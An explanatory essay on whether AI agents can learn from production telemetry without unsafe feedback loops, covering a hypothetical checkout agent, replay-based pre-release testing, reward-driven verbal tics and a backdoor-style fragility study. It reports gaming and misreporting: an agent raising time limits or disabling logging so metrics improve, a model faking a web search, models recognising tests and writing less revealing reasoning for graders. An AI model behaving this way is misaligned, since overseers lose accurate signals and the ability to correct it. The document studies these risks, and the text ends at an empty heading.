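# Can production telemetry guide what an AI plans next without creating unsafe learning loops?

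## How production data reaches an AI's next plan

Production telemetry is the record that a live software system, as opposed to a test copy, produces about itself and its users. It includes logs (dated lines of text, usually one per event), measurements such as error counts and response times, traces (the path of a single request through the system, with the time spent in each part), user ratings and incident reports. For most of computing's history, people read these records and decided what to repair or build next. AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, now do some of that work. *Self-driving infrastructure* (Ubl, Occhino and Fein, 2025) describes an agent at Vercel, a web hosting company, that analyses production data and writes changes to the customer's code.

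Production data can help an agent improve its own code. Engineers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, had an agent write a replacement for Redis, a widely used data store. Keles, Menon and colleagues report in *Closing the verification loop* that the new program answered about as fast as the original but used eight times the memory, partly because it reserved space in a way that suited a small benchmark. With live memory measurements, the agent proposed three savings within minutes and cut memory use by 87%.

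Every such change alters the records the AI will read next. If the AI also draws lessons from those records, a mistaken lesson can shape the evidence that would have corrected it. How serious this problem is depends on what the planner (the AI that decides what to do or build next) can read, what it may change, and what it carries forward from one job to the next.

### A checkout service with rising timeouts

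Suppose an online shop puts an AI agent in charge of its checkout service, the software that takes orders and payments. Before the payment page appears, the service asks a database for the customer's saved addresses. If no answer comes within two seconds, the service gives up, shows the customer an apology and logs an error, a timeout. One Monday the share of requests that time out climbs from 0.2% to 4%. The agent has four remedies within reach:

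- fix the slow query, the database request behind the delay;
- raise the time limit from two seconds to ten;
- add retries, so that the service asks the database again whenever an answer is late;
- stop logging the error.

Each of these lowers the number of logged timeouts, at least for a while. Fixing the query makes answers arrive sooner. Raising the limit means a five-second answer no longer counts as late, though the customer still waits five seconds and may leave. Retries help requests that failed by chance, but they also send more work to an already overloaded database. Turning off logging reduces the count to zero, while customers still see the same apology.

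All of these except the last are ordinary moves. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells an operations agent that may recommend higher rate limits as an immediate mitigation when traffic exceeds the current ones. In another of the company's examples, the agent recommends a database index that cuts response times from 2,500–3,500 milliseconds to under 100. Raising the limit can be the right call during an overnight incident, with the index added later that week. It becomes a problem if the index is never added and the agent's notes list the higher limit as the fix.

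### One turn of the loop

The standard design for such a system predates language models. In 2001 IBM warned of a looming crisis of software complexity and proposed computers that manage themselves, much as the autonomic nervous system regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. Kephart and Chess set out the design in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). A manager program oversees a managed element, such as a server or a database, by repeating four activities (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) that use a shared store of knowledge. Engineers call this loop MAPE-K. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) still uses it as the reference model, and separates the managed system, which serves users, from the managing system, which adjusts it. In the shop, the checkout service is the managed system and the agent is the managing system.

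On Monday the agent begins by monitoring the checkout, collecting timeout counts, traces of slow requests and a list of recent releases. The shop's telemetry also covers the agent's own work. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), detailed agent telemetry can include prompts, the arguments the agent passes to its tools, permission requests, test results, rejected alternatives, human interventions and the final outcome.

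Next the agent analyses the traces, which show that one query takes up most of the two seconds and that it slowed down after Friday's release. Real diagnoses are rarely this clear. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) built a MAPE loop around an assistant that answers questions for more than 30,000 NVIDIA employees. In three months users gave 495 answers a thumbs-down. The team traced 26 of them to a component that sent the question to the wrong specialist module, and estimated that another 3.2% came from bad rewording, as when "RESS planning team" became "Resource Planning team" instead of Real Estate & Site Services. The team repaired both faults, which together account for less than a tenth of the thumbs-down ratings.

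The agent then plans by weighing the four remedies against each other. To execute the plan, it writes the change, runs the tests, gets any required approval and releases the new version. Every step draws on the shared knowledge, which holds a map of the service, the current limits and notes from earlier incidents. After the release, the agent monitors again, and its new data comes from a checkout service that it has changed.

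Kephart and Chess expected automation to first gather information for human administrators, then advise them, and only later make and carry out lower-level decisions. That is roughly what has happened. In November 2025 every recommendation from Vercel's agent still needed human approval, and Ubl and colleagues said that more tasks would move to full autonomy over time. AWS's agent proposes the exact operation and the steps for undoing it, then waits for a person to approve. Microsoft describes an autonomous mode in which its operations agent acknowledges an alert about server errors and starts checking the affected resource by itself.

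### Control loops and learning loops

In lecture slides, IBM (2004) called self-management a control loop driven by what the system observes. In its example, a website had a sudden surge of visitors. One module forecast the load, another estimated how many servers the site would need, and a controller changed the number. If the same surge came the next day, the site would respond in the same way. A control loop uses a fixed rule to choose actions from its readings, while a learning loop uses the readings to change that rule. If the checkout agent received Monday's telemetry again a month later and responded differently because of the incidents in between, it would have been learning.

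Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), give notation that makes the difference exact. At each step $t$ a system receives an input $x_t$, produces an output $y_t$ and gets feedback $r_t$. It also has an internal state $z_t$, which covers everything it carries over from the past: memories, settings, model weights. It draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on both the state and the input:

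$$y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid z_t, x_t).$$

In a frozen system the state never moves, so $z_t = z_0$ throughout. In a learning system an update mechanism, call it $U$, produces a new state after each step:

$$z_{t+1} = U(z_t, x_t, y_t, r_t).$$

In both control loops and learning loops, the next input $x_{t+1}$ can depend on the last output $y_t$. For example, when a controller adds servers, it shortens the queue it measures. In a learning loop, the past also affects the future through $z$.

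Many products run both loops at different speeds. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (2025) specifies a fast Execution Loop and a slow Evolution Loop, both of which follow the monitor-analyse-plan-execute pattern. The Execution Loop consults long-term memory while the agent works on a task. After the task, the Evolution Loop reads the whole record, looks for repeated failures or better strategies, and rewrites the memory.

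Someone has to decide which parts of the system the AI may edit in the slow loop and which evidence it gets at each update. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) calls these "hidden" design choices, and its experiments suggest that they matter a great deal. When an AI rewrote programs that play Atari games, showing it a long stretch of play before each revision gave better results in four games, and showing it a single move gave better results in the other four. For the checkout agent, the most important of these choices is whether it may edit the logging code.

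It is harder to say how common learning loops are in practice. Nie and colleagues cite a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated optimisation, but they also note that learning loops have become an accepted design in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found that lasting self-modification was still limited across the applications they surveyed. The operations agents from AWS and Microsoft, however, have it built in.

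### Four places to keep a lesson

A lesson from a production incident can end up in the agent's current context, in stored memory and instructions, in constraints, or in the model's weights. Where it ends up determines how long it lasts and how many later decisions it affects.

The current context is the text the model sees while it works. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, used it to steer coding agents. After each turn in which an agent changed code, their software inserted a short message naming any changed function with too many branching paths, or any changed lines that the tests skipped. Across three benchmarks and four models, the messages about branching significantly reduced the build-up of tangled code and did not affect correctness on separate tests. This feedback is lost when the session ends unless something saves it.

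Agents can carry production data into later plans through stored memory and instructions. Microsoft's operations agent indexes each conversation after 30 minutes of inactivity, recording the symptoms, the root cause, and which steps worked and which didn't. According to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*, it also maintains an overview file of about 2,000 characters that it reads at the start of every conversation, and when a fault recurs it looks first at past sessions on the same resource. AWS's *Learned Skills* describes files of advice that the agent generates from its own investigations, one of which it refreshes every 30 investigations. Where the agent has live access, it checks the patterns against the customer's systems and drops the ones it disproves. An operator can read these files and switch them off.

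A constraint is a rule that limits what the planner or its product may do, such as a test, a permission, a rate limit, or a blocked action. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team built a product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. The team used review comments and bugs that users had hit to update the documentation. When documentation proved too weak, the team turned the advice into automatic checks that reject code that violates it. At Datadog, a mismatch between the checks' predictions and telemetry also led to new checks. Both teams mostly describe tightening constraints, but the same process can loosen them, for instance if the checkout agent loosens the test that fails any response slower than two seconds.

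NVIDIA's team used the complaints about its assistant to train a smaller routing model, with 8 billion weights (the numbers inside a model that training sets) instead of 70 billion. The smaller model chose the right specialist 96% of the time and cut response time by 70%. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, goes further and trains on signals from live use.

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort continual learning, meaning learning after release, into three levels by what changes. Their levels overlap with these four places but do not match them one for one.

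| Where the lesson stays | Checkout example | How long it lasts | Level in Pacchiardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | "Restarting did not help" | Until the session ends | Level 1, in-context |
| Stored memory and instructions | A note: "for checkout timeouts, raise the limit" | Until someone, or the agent, edits it | Level 2, storage-based |
| Constraints | A test that now accepts ten-second responses | Until someone changes the rule | No level of its own |
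| Weights | A model trained on incidents the agent closed | Until further training | Level 3, parameter-based |

The mismatch matters in three rows. Pacchiardi and colleagues count in-context adaptation as learning, but a loop that loses its lessons when the session ends is closer to a control loop, because it starts the next incident with the same rule as before. A single session can still contain a good deal of drift when agents work for six hours at a stretch, as Lopopolo reports. Pacchiardi and colleagues also classify tools and permissions separately, as "affordances" that condition behaviour in particular settings. They leave out new releases and deliberate fine-tuning because those don't adapt continuously and automatically, so NVIDIA's retrained router falls outside their scheme. It is still a learning loop in the broader sense, because user complaints changed the rule that picks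 the specialist. The people involved in that loop made it slower, which gave them a chance to inspect the changes.

### What makes a learning loop unsafe

A learning loop is unsafe if it moves a system towards behaviour its operators would reject and the loop's own signals don't show this. The checkout agent can illustrate both a safe loop and an unsafe one.

Suppose the agent adds retries on Monday, sees timeouts fall, and saves a note to add three retries whenever timeouts rise. On the next sale day the database slows again. The agent follows the note, each late request becomes up to four requests, and the database collapses. Timeouts jump to 60%, an alarm goes off, and an engineer removes the retries and deletes the note. The agent had learned a bad lesson, but the readings it acts on exposed it. Kephart and Chess described this kind of failure in an accounting system that installs an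 upgrade, finds faulty output within minutes, returns to the old version, and uses the logs to identify the module at fault.

Now suppose the agent raises the time limit to ten seconds. Timeouts fall below their old level, so it closes the incident and records that a higher limit resolves checkout timeouts. But some customers close the page after four or five seconds, which produces no timeout. When the database slows further in the spring, the agent finds its note and raises the limit to thirty seconds. This loop is unsafe because every reading the agent consults suggests that raising the limit works, while the shop loses orders.

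A sample in Microsoft's documentation of what its agent stores shows a mild version of the same pattern. The symptoms are server errors with memory at 95%, the root cause is a memory leak in a recent release, and the resolution that "worked" is a move to a larger server. The larger server has more memory for the leak to fill, but the leak remains. The sample also records the leak, so an agent or engineer who reads the whole entry could choose a better fix next time.

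The definition leaves some failures out. If the shop's managers know about the ten-second wait and accept it for the length of a sale, they have not rejected anything. If the agent switches off logging once and keeps no lesson from it, the action is harmful but is not a learning loop. A sales report that goes to somebody else does not make the loop safe, because it can help the shop only if a person connects the falling orders with a time limit that the agent changed in March.

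### The argument in four premises

The worry about learning from production comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. The AI's actions change the telemetry it later reads.
2. Telemetry captures only part of what people want, and the loop keeps the versions that improve it.
3. What the AI learns persists and carries over to new cases.
4. Checks miss the error or find it too late.

An AI that learns from production telemetry will tend to drift towards behaviour its operators would reject, and the drift will not show up in its own signals.

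Few people dispute that a system's actions change its later readings. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a passive form, in which the environment reacts (customers press "pay" again when the page stalls), from an active one, in which the system picks its own next input (the agent decides which log to open). The effect grows when several agents are learning. Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, pointed out that each agent's learning changes the environment of the others, so the learning may never settle. The size of the effect in a given system remains an open question. For example, changing the checkout's time limit changes the timeout count a lot but may change the shop's total sales only a little.

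The NVIDIA assistant shows how partial user feedback can be. It handled around 2,000 questions a week and received 495 thumbs-down in three months, or roughly one for every fifty questions. Shukla and colleagues add that few users leave feedback, that dissatisfied users do so more readily, and that their comments sometimes name the wrong cause. These flaws matter much more when a process selects whatever raises the ratings than when people only glance at them. Kephart and Chess described the general problem in 2003. They predicted that self-managing systems would reduce human error overall but greatly magnify any mistake people made in stating the goals, and that such mistakes would be very difficult to trace.

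The evidence that lessons persist and spread is more mixed. Lessons clearly persist, since the products are designed to store them. Lopopolo reports that Codex copied patterns already in the code, including poor ones, and that the team spent every Friday cleaning up before it automated the job. As evidence that lessons spread to unrelated behaviour, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that mentioned goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality, and models that became broadly harmful after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Both cases come from deliberate training runs, and Pacchiardi and colleagues say only that similar failures are plausible in systems that learn by themselves after release.

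Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testing a general-purpose system after every update is infeasible when it adapts often and separately for each user, and that monitors tuned on the released version may miss failures that develop later. Keles and colleagues are far more optimistic about automatic checks, but concede that incomplete ones can produce confidence in incorrect behaviour. They propose collecting more telemetry to expose the gaps. This works for bugs that lose messages or double response times, but it helps less with customers who leave at the fifth second, unless the telemetry also measures departures.

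The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the shop measured everything it cared about, improving the measurements would mean improving the shop. If the agent kept no lessons from one day to the next, it might still raise the time limit once, but it would not learn to prefer raising limits. If a check caught the lost orders within a day, the damage would be serious but brief, as with the collapsed database. The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that the bad remedy is easier to find than the good one, or moves the number further. Otherwise, selection by telemetry would not favour it. Raising a time limit means changing one figure in a configuration file, while fixing the query may mean redesigning a table that six other services use.

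## How live feedback differs from offline evaluation and retraining

Restarting the checkout service takes one command and often clears the symptom, but it leaves the fault in place. Suppose the agent has restarted the service in most of its past incidents, and the shop's engineers wonder whether it should patch the code instead. They could use production data in three ways. In offline evaluation, they test a patching version on recorded or constructed incidents without letting it act on the live shop. In retraining, they update the model's weights on a batch of past incidents and release the result as a new version. With live feedback, they let the agent learn from real incidents as it handles them.

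| | Offline evaluation | Retraining | Live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version produced the data? | An earlier version, or people who wrote test cases | Earlier versions, often over months | The version in use, or one a few hours old |
| Is the tested version the one in use? | Yes, if the shop releases it unchanged | Yes, until the next release | Only if every update gets its own test |
| How quickly does a lesson take effect? | When someone acts on the result | Weeks to months | Minutes for a note, hours for weights |
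| Who can stop it? | Whoever approves the release | Whoever picks the data or approves the release | Whoever can pause updates, if they notice in time |

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual life of a language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Outside testers depend on the freeze because it ensures that users get the same model the testers examined. Their report stays valid until the developer releases a new version. If the model keeps learning after release, the report becomes more out of date with every update.

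Retraining becomes more like live feedback as releases come faster. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update, while most other providers release a new model every few months. Tab's weights stay fixed between releases, as in ordinary retraining, but people have only about two hours to notice a mistake before the next version builds on it.

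### What old logs reveal about a new version

The easiest evidence to get about patching is already in the shop's logs. In the last 1,000 incidents, the old version restarted the service 900 times and patched the code 100 times, and 80 of the patches resolved the incident. Offline evaluation would use these logs to estimate how many of the 1,000 incidents a version that always patches would have resolved.

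If the old version chose at random, patching one time in ten, then each patched incident can stand in for ten incidents. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. Write $a_i$ for the action in incident $i$, $p_i$ for the probability that the old version would patch it, and $r_i$ for the result (1 if resolved, 0 if not). The estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i=\text{patch}]}{p_i}\,r_i=\frac{80\times 10}{1000}=80\%.$$

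The 95% interval is wide, from about 63% to 97%, whereas 1,000 real patches would have given 80% plus or minus 2.5 points. Part of the extra uncertainty comes from chance variation in how many incidents the old version patched. If it had patched 110 and resolved 88, the formula would give 88%, even though the success rate among patches is still 80%. Dividing by the number of patches instead removes that problem and narrows the interval to roughly 72% to 88%.

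Real agents rarely choose at random, and this can do more damage than a small sample. Suppose 200 of the incidents followed a recent release, which makes the cause easy to find, and the old version patched 80 of them and resolved 72. The other 800 had no obvious cause, and it patched only 20 of those and resolved 8. The totals are the same as before, 100 patches and 80 successes. But now each patch in the easy group stands for 2.5 incidents and each patch in the hard group stands for 40, so the estimate is

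$$\frac{72\times 2.5+8\times 40}{1000}=50\%.$$

An analyst who saw only the totals would have predicted an 80% success rate. The corrected figure is still uncertain, because 320 of its 500 expected successes are extrapolated from eight actual ones. The shop can calculate it only if it recorded how likely the old version was to patch each kind of incident, which ordinary logs don't include.

If the old version had never patched anything, $p_i$ would be zero and the formula would have no patch outcomes to divide by it. The logs would contain no evidence about patching, however many incidents they covered. The shop could avoid this by having the agent patch a small random share of low-risk incidents, though this would lead to some worse outcomes.

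The gap grows when a repair takes several decisions. If a repair takes three steps that the old version would each have chosen one time in ten, only about one incident in a thousand contains the whole repair. The logged incidents also all come from a system whose agent mostly restarted things. A month of constant patching would lead to fewer repeat failures and some new ones caused by the patches, and reweighting the old records can't reveal incidents that haven't happened yet.

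Cursor has the same difficulty when it trains. Tab learns by a policy gradient method, where "policy" means the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In standard notation, with $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability that weights $\theta$ give to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ for the reward, the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)\big].$$

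The average is taken over actions sampled from the model's current weights. Once Cursor updates the weights, the data it has already collected comes from the previous version, so it has to release the new version to collect more on-policy data, meaning data from the version being trained. Engineers could reweight the old data, as the shop did with its patches, but the further the new version moves from the old one, the more the result depends on a few heavily weighted cases.

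### Replaying past conversations with a candidate model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI get around the missing actions by having the new model act in old situations. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders (another language model with fixed instructions) count instances of known kinds. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic to check its forecasts.

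This method doesn't depend on what the old model would have done. But it doesn't show how the user would have responded to the new reply, so a grader has to judge it. The shop's logs do record real outcomes, but only for actions the old version took.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool returned. They compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero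 on those prompts while the rate in real use rose and fell.

Replay also gave usable estimates of how often misbehaviours occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour and a release. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or about 7.

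A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, did about as well as replay overall. Replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories and less accurate in the other nine, and its average score was no better. It did better on the large changes, which matter most, and was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least half. But this is a much more modest result than 92% against 54%. The testing conditions were good but not perfect. The team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the production data, but after the model's release, and it made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

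The largest miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a closer prediction. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so changes in what users ask could not explain the errors. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay software and the real product. The team estimates that without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict users.

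Two limits look harder to remove. The first is that OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The second is that letting an unreleased candidate run commands on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool results and read-only network access. The imitation fooled a judging model 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would mean the judge did no better than chance. The checkout agent could be tested on a copy of the shop in the same way, but the copy would have no customers, so the test could not show whether they would leave at the fifth second.

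Another result supports replay over constructed tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. When asked whether a session was a test, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of sessions from conventional test suites.

By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a simulation for a release decision. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a run on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. Graders in the earlier study read that text to look for deception. If the new run relied on it too, some of the drop could come from less revealing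 reasoning.

### Retraining is a slower loop

Retraining can also create a feedback loop, because a retrained model often learns from text that an earlier model wrote. Each cycle takes months, and people choose the data and test the result, but this doesn't necessarily make retraining a safe alternative to live feedback.

The best-documented example is a verbal habit that OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces through several generations of the company's models. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

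Mentions of creatures such as goblins became more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. A second investigation, using production traffic, found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, roughly 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. During training, OpenAI had scored the model on how well it played the nerdy character. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that score tended to be higher for answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin than for answers to the same problem that didn't.

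The reward applied only when the model was playing the nerdy character, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it wasn't. According to OpenAI, training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contained the tic, so the model produced it more often. Some of the model's answers were then used in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses, and this strengthened the habit. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, they found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

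By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Although that model never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model to avoid mentioning them.

OpenAI did not train the same model with and without the reused text, which would have settled how much that text contributed. The spread of the reward's effects to other settings might account for much of the rise. Still, the case fits the definition of an unsafe learning loop, in a harmless form, because the reward meant to steer the model favoured behaviour the company did not want. No test score collapsed. Users and employees noticed the behaviour, and production telemetry pointed to the cause.

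Four months passed between the first sign and the diagnosis, and the next training run started before the diagnosis. Even a slow loop can carry a problem forward if diagnosis takes longer than the gap between training runs. A worse habit that fewer people found funny could have spread the same way.

### The case for learning from live users

Developers usually train coding models in simulated workspaces, where the model edits files and runs tests. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that these workspaces simulate the computer well but the user poorly. People using Composer, Cursor's coding agent, change their minds, give vague instructions, and accept or undo its work for reasons a simulated user would not have. Learning from real sessions removes the need to guess how users will behave.

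Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from sessions with its current model, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs its test suites on the updated model and releases it if nothing is significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In comparisons with randomly assigned users, code written by the updated model stayed in the project 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Live training led Tab to make 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

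Cursor's figures come from randomised comparisons among real users, which are better evidence of what users do than any offline test. But Cursor measured success with quantities close to the ones it trained on. Users might keep code that contains a security hole, and none of these figures would reveal it.

OpenAI's replay experiments give some independent support for using fresh data. When Williams and colleagues replayed public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the average error grew from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. They also found that a typical misbehaviour's rate varied more over a single model's life than between successive models, although changes to the model's instructions may explain some of that variation. A model's behaviour in use depends on what people are asking of it at the time, which a test set written a year earlier can't reflect.

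The case for live feedback also rests on more everyday problems. A model whose training ended in January does not know about a programming library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake in a customer's code even after a hundred corrections. Offline evaluation can reveal that mistake but not fix it. Similarly, the checkout agent could face the same incident every Monday until next quarter's model is released with a fix.

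### Losing the last move

Before release, a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and tests the result. If the developer then freezes the weights until the next version, this safety work is the last thing to shape the model, which some safety researchers call the last-mover advantage. The developer loses that advantage if the system keeps learning after release, because what it learns from users and their data can change its behavior after the safety work.

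Each of the developer's measures becomes less effective. A user can reintroduce filtered material, including in pieces small enough to pass a filter that checks them one at a time. Monitoring also becomes less reliable if the agent learns from the monitor's verdicts, because the agent is then in effect training to get past the monitor.

Live feedback may weaken an assistant's refusals even if nobody attacks them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that refuses to help with an exploit, and a user who replies that they test security for a living. Most users who push back like this are honest. If the assistant learns from whether people end up satisfied, it gradually learns that objections to a refusal are usually justified, and it refuses less. This is a thought experiment, but each step is an ordinary consequence of learning from satisfaction. More frequent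 testing is also risky, because a system that learns from its test sessions may learn to pass tests. Operators would have to keep those sessions out of the learning data.

How much of this applies depends on whether an update can reach users untested. Cursor tests every Composer version before releasing it, but its five-hour cycle limits how thorough those tests can be, since outside experts might spend weeks probing a model. A slower schedule doesn't guarantee that testing will catch problems either. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had passed its offline tests but flattered users.

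The argument is stronger for systems that adapt separately to each user, and in those systems it matters a lot where a lesson is stored. An operator can delete a bad lesson from a text file, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody has a reliable way to remove a single lesson from a model's weights. The developer can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but the model then loses everything it has learned since.

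### A passed test and a single update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICML, proves that a model can pass every test and then go wrong after one small, benign update.

They begin with a set $\mathcal{O}$ of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question and an answer the model must not give. A model is statically aligned if it gives none of these answers. Now let the developer update the weights $\theta$ once, with step size $\alpha$, on a dataset $\mathcal{V}$ that may have nothing to do with the forbidden questions:

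$$\theta_+ = \theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{V}).$$

Bakman and colleagues call the model robust to $\mathcal{V}$ if it still gives no forbidden answers, whatever the step size. They prove that static alignment does not imply robustness, and that no black-box test, meaning one that uses only the model's answers to questions, can certify robustness, even with unlimited questions.

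The proof relies on the fact that models with different weights can compute the same function. For example, a toy model might multiply its input by two numbers, $w_1$ and $w_2$. One copy has both set to 1, and another has $w_1=0.1$ and $w_2=10$. Both return their input unchanged, so they can't be distinguished by their outputs. Each copy is then trained for one step, with step size 0.01, on a single example whose input is 1 and target output is 0. In the first copy, both numbers fall to 0.99, and the output for input 1 drops from 1 to about 0.98. In the second copy, the gradient for $w_1$ is ten times larger because it is multiplied by $w_2$, so the step takes $w_1$ from 0.1 to 0 and the output drops to 0. In a wider network, the hidden numbers can be arranged so that one update produces a chosen forbidden answer to a chosen question.

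The formal proof assumes a network whose last two layers are linear, updates to only those layers, and a squared-error loss, though Bakman and colleagues expect the argument to extend to other losses. It also excludes some special cases, such as an update on examples the model already gets exactly right. Most importantly, it shows that a robust model has a fragile counterpart that answers every question identically, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce that counterpart.

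To test whether real language models could behave this way, the team trained two small ones, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, to behave well at first but badly after one update on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the modified Llama model gave safe responses 95% of the time before the update and 9% afterwards. It also went from revealing none of the private facts it was supposed to have forgotten to revealing all of them. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6% because it began to give false answers. The unmodified Llama model hardly changed after the same update, going from 97.5% to 97.3% on AdvBench.

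Whether the model failed depended on the update. Different examples from the same collection triggered the failure almost as well, but with a set of school mathematics problems the fragile Llama model stayed 92% safe. When Bakman and colleagues used steps a tenth of the size, they could not build a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterwards. They do not claim that such fragility arises in normal training, though they think milder forms that need many updates might.

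For the shop, the result means that passing the tests does not guarantee that a model can safely go on learning. The stability of the unmodified models suggests that ordinary models are not this fragile. Testing after each update can still catch the problem, because a fragile model that has gone wrong fails the same questions it passed before. The danger is greatest where somebody else supplied the weights and might have tampered with them, and where updates go live before anyone repeats the test.

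### Testing where the learning leads

If evaluators can learn so little about later versions of a system from one snapshot, they could track how the system changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose describing a learning system by its behavioural profile, meaning what it can do and tends to do, and following how that profile changes with experience. They want evaluators to determine which profiles the system could reach and which one a particular copy is moving towards now.

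One proposal is to test the system in sandboxes. An evaluator runs many copies through long simulated histories, some with ordinary users, some with attackers, and some in which the system chooses its own next task. The evaluator periodically switches learning off, runs the usual tests, and records the results. For example, a shop could run its agent through a simulated year of incidents fifty times and count how many copies end up raising time limits by habit.

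The recorded histories then serve as training data for a monitor that forecasts a system's later profile, with a stated uncertainty, from its current state and upcoming inputs. When the forecast looks bad or the system becomes hard to forecast, operators can step in before the behaviour changes.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two ways that offline tests could fail to predict how an agent behaves under live feedback, both familiar from physics. The system may be chaotic, so that two copies with almost identical histories drift far apart, as weather forecasts do after a couple of weeks. It may also have several attractors, states that it settles into and rarely leaves. An agent whose first few notes recommend raising limits may go on raising them, while a copy whose first week went better settles into fixing queries. Fifty good runs in a sandbox can't rule out a bad attractor, because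 the next run might reach it. Nor can any finite number of well-behaved runs prove that the system isn't chaotic, although one pair of diverging runs would prove that it is.

Nobody yet knows how common either problem is in real systems, and Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend measuring this in memory features already in use. They also suggest making systems easier to forecast, for example with update rules that make diverging copies converge over time, limits on how much experience a system may accumulate, or a switch that pauses learning when the monitor can no longer track the system.

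Forecasting matters most where engineers can't feasibly test after every update, as with a chatbot that learns separately from each of its users. The checkout agent is much easier to test because it has one shop, one set of notes and a few dozen kinds of incident. Before any new note takes effect, the engineers could replay a hundred old incidents on a copy of the service and see what the agent does.

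## When a feedback loop settles and when it runs away

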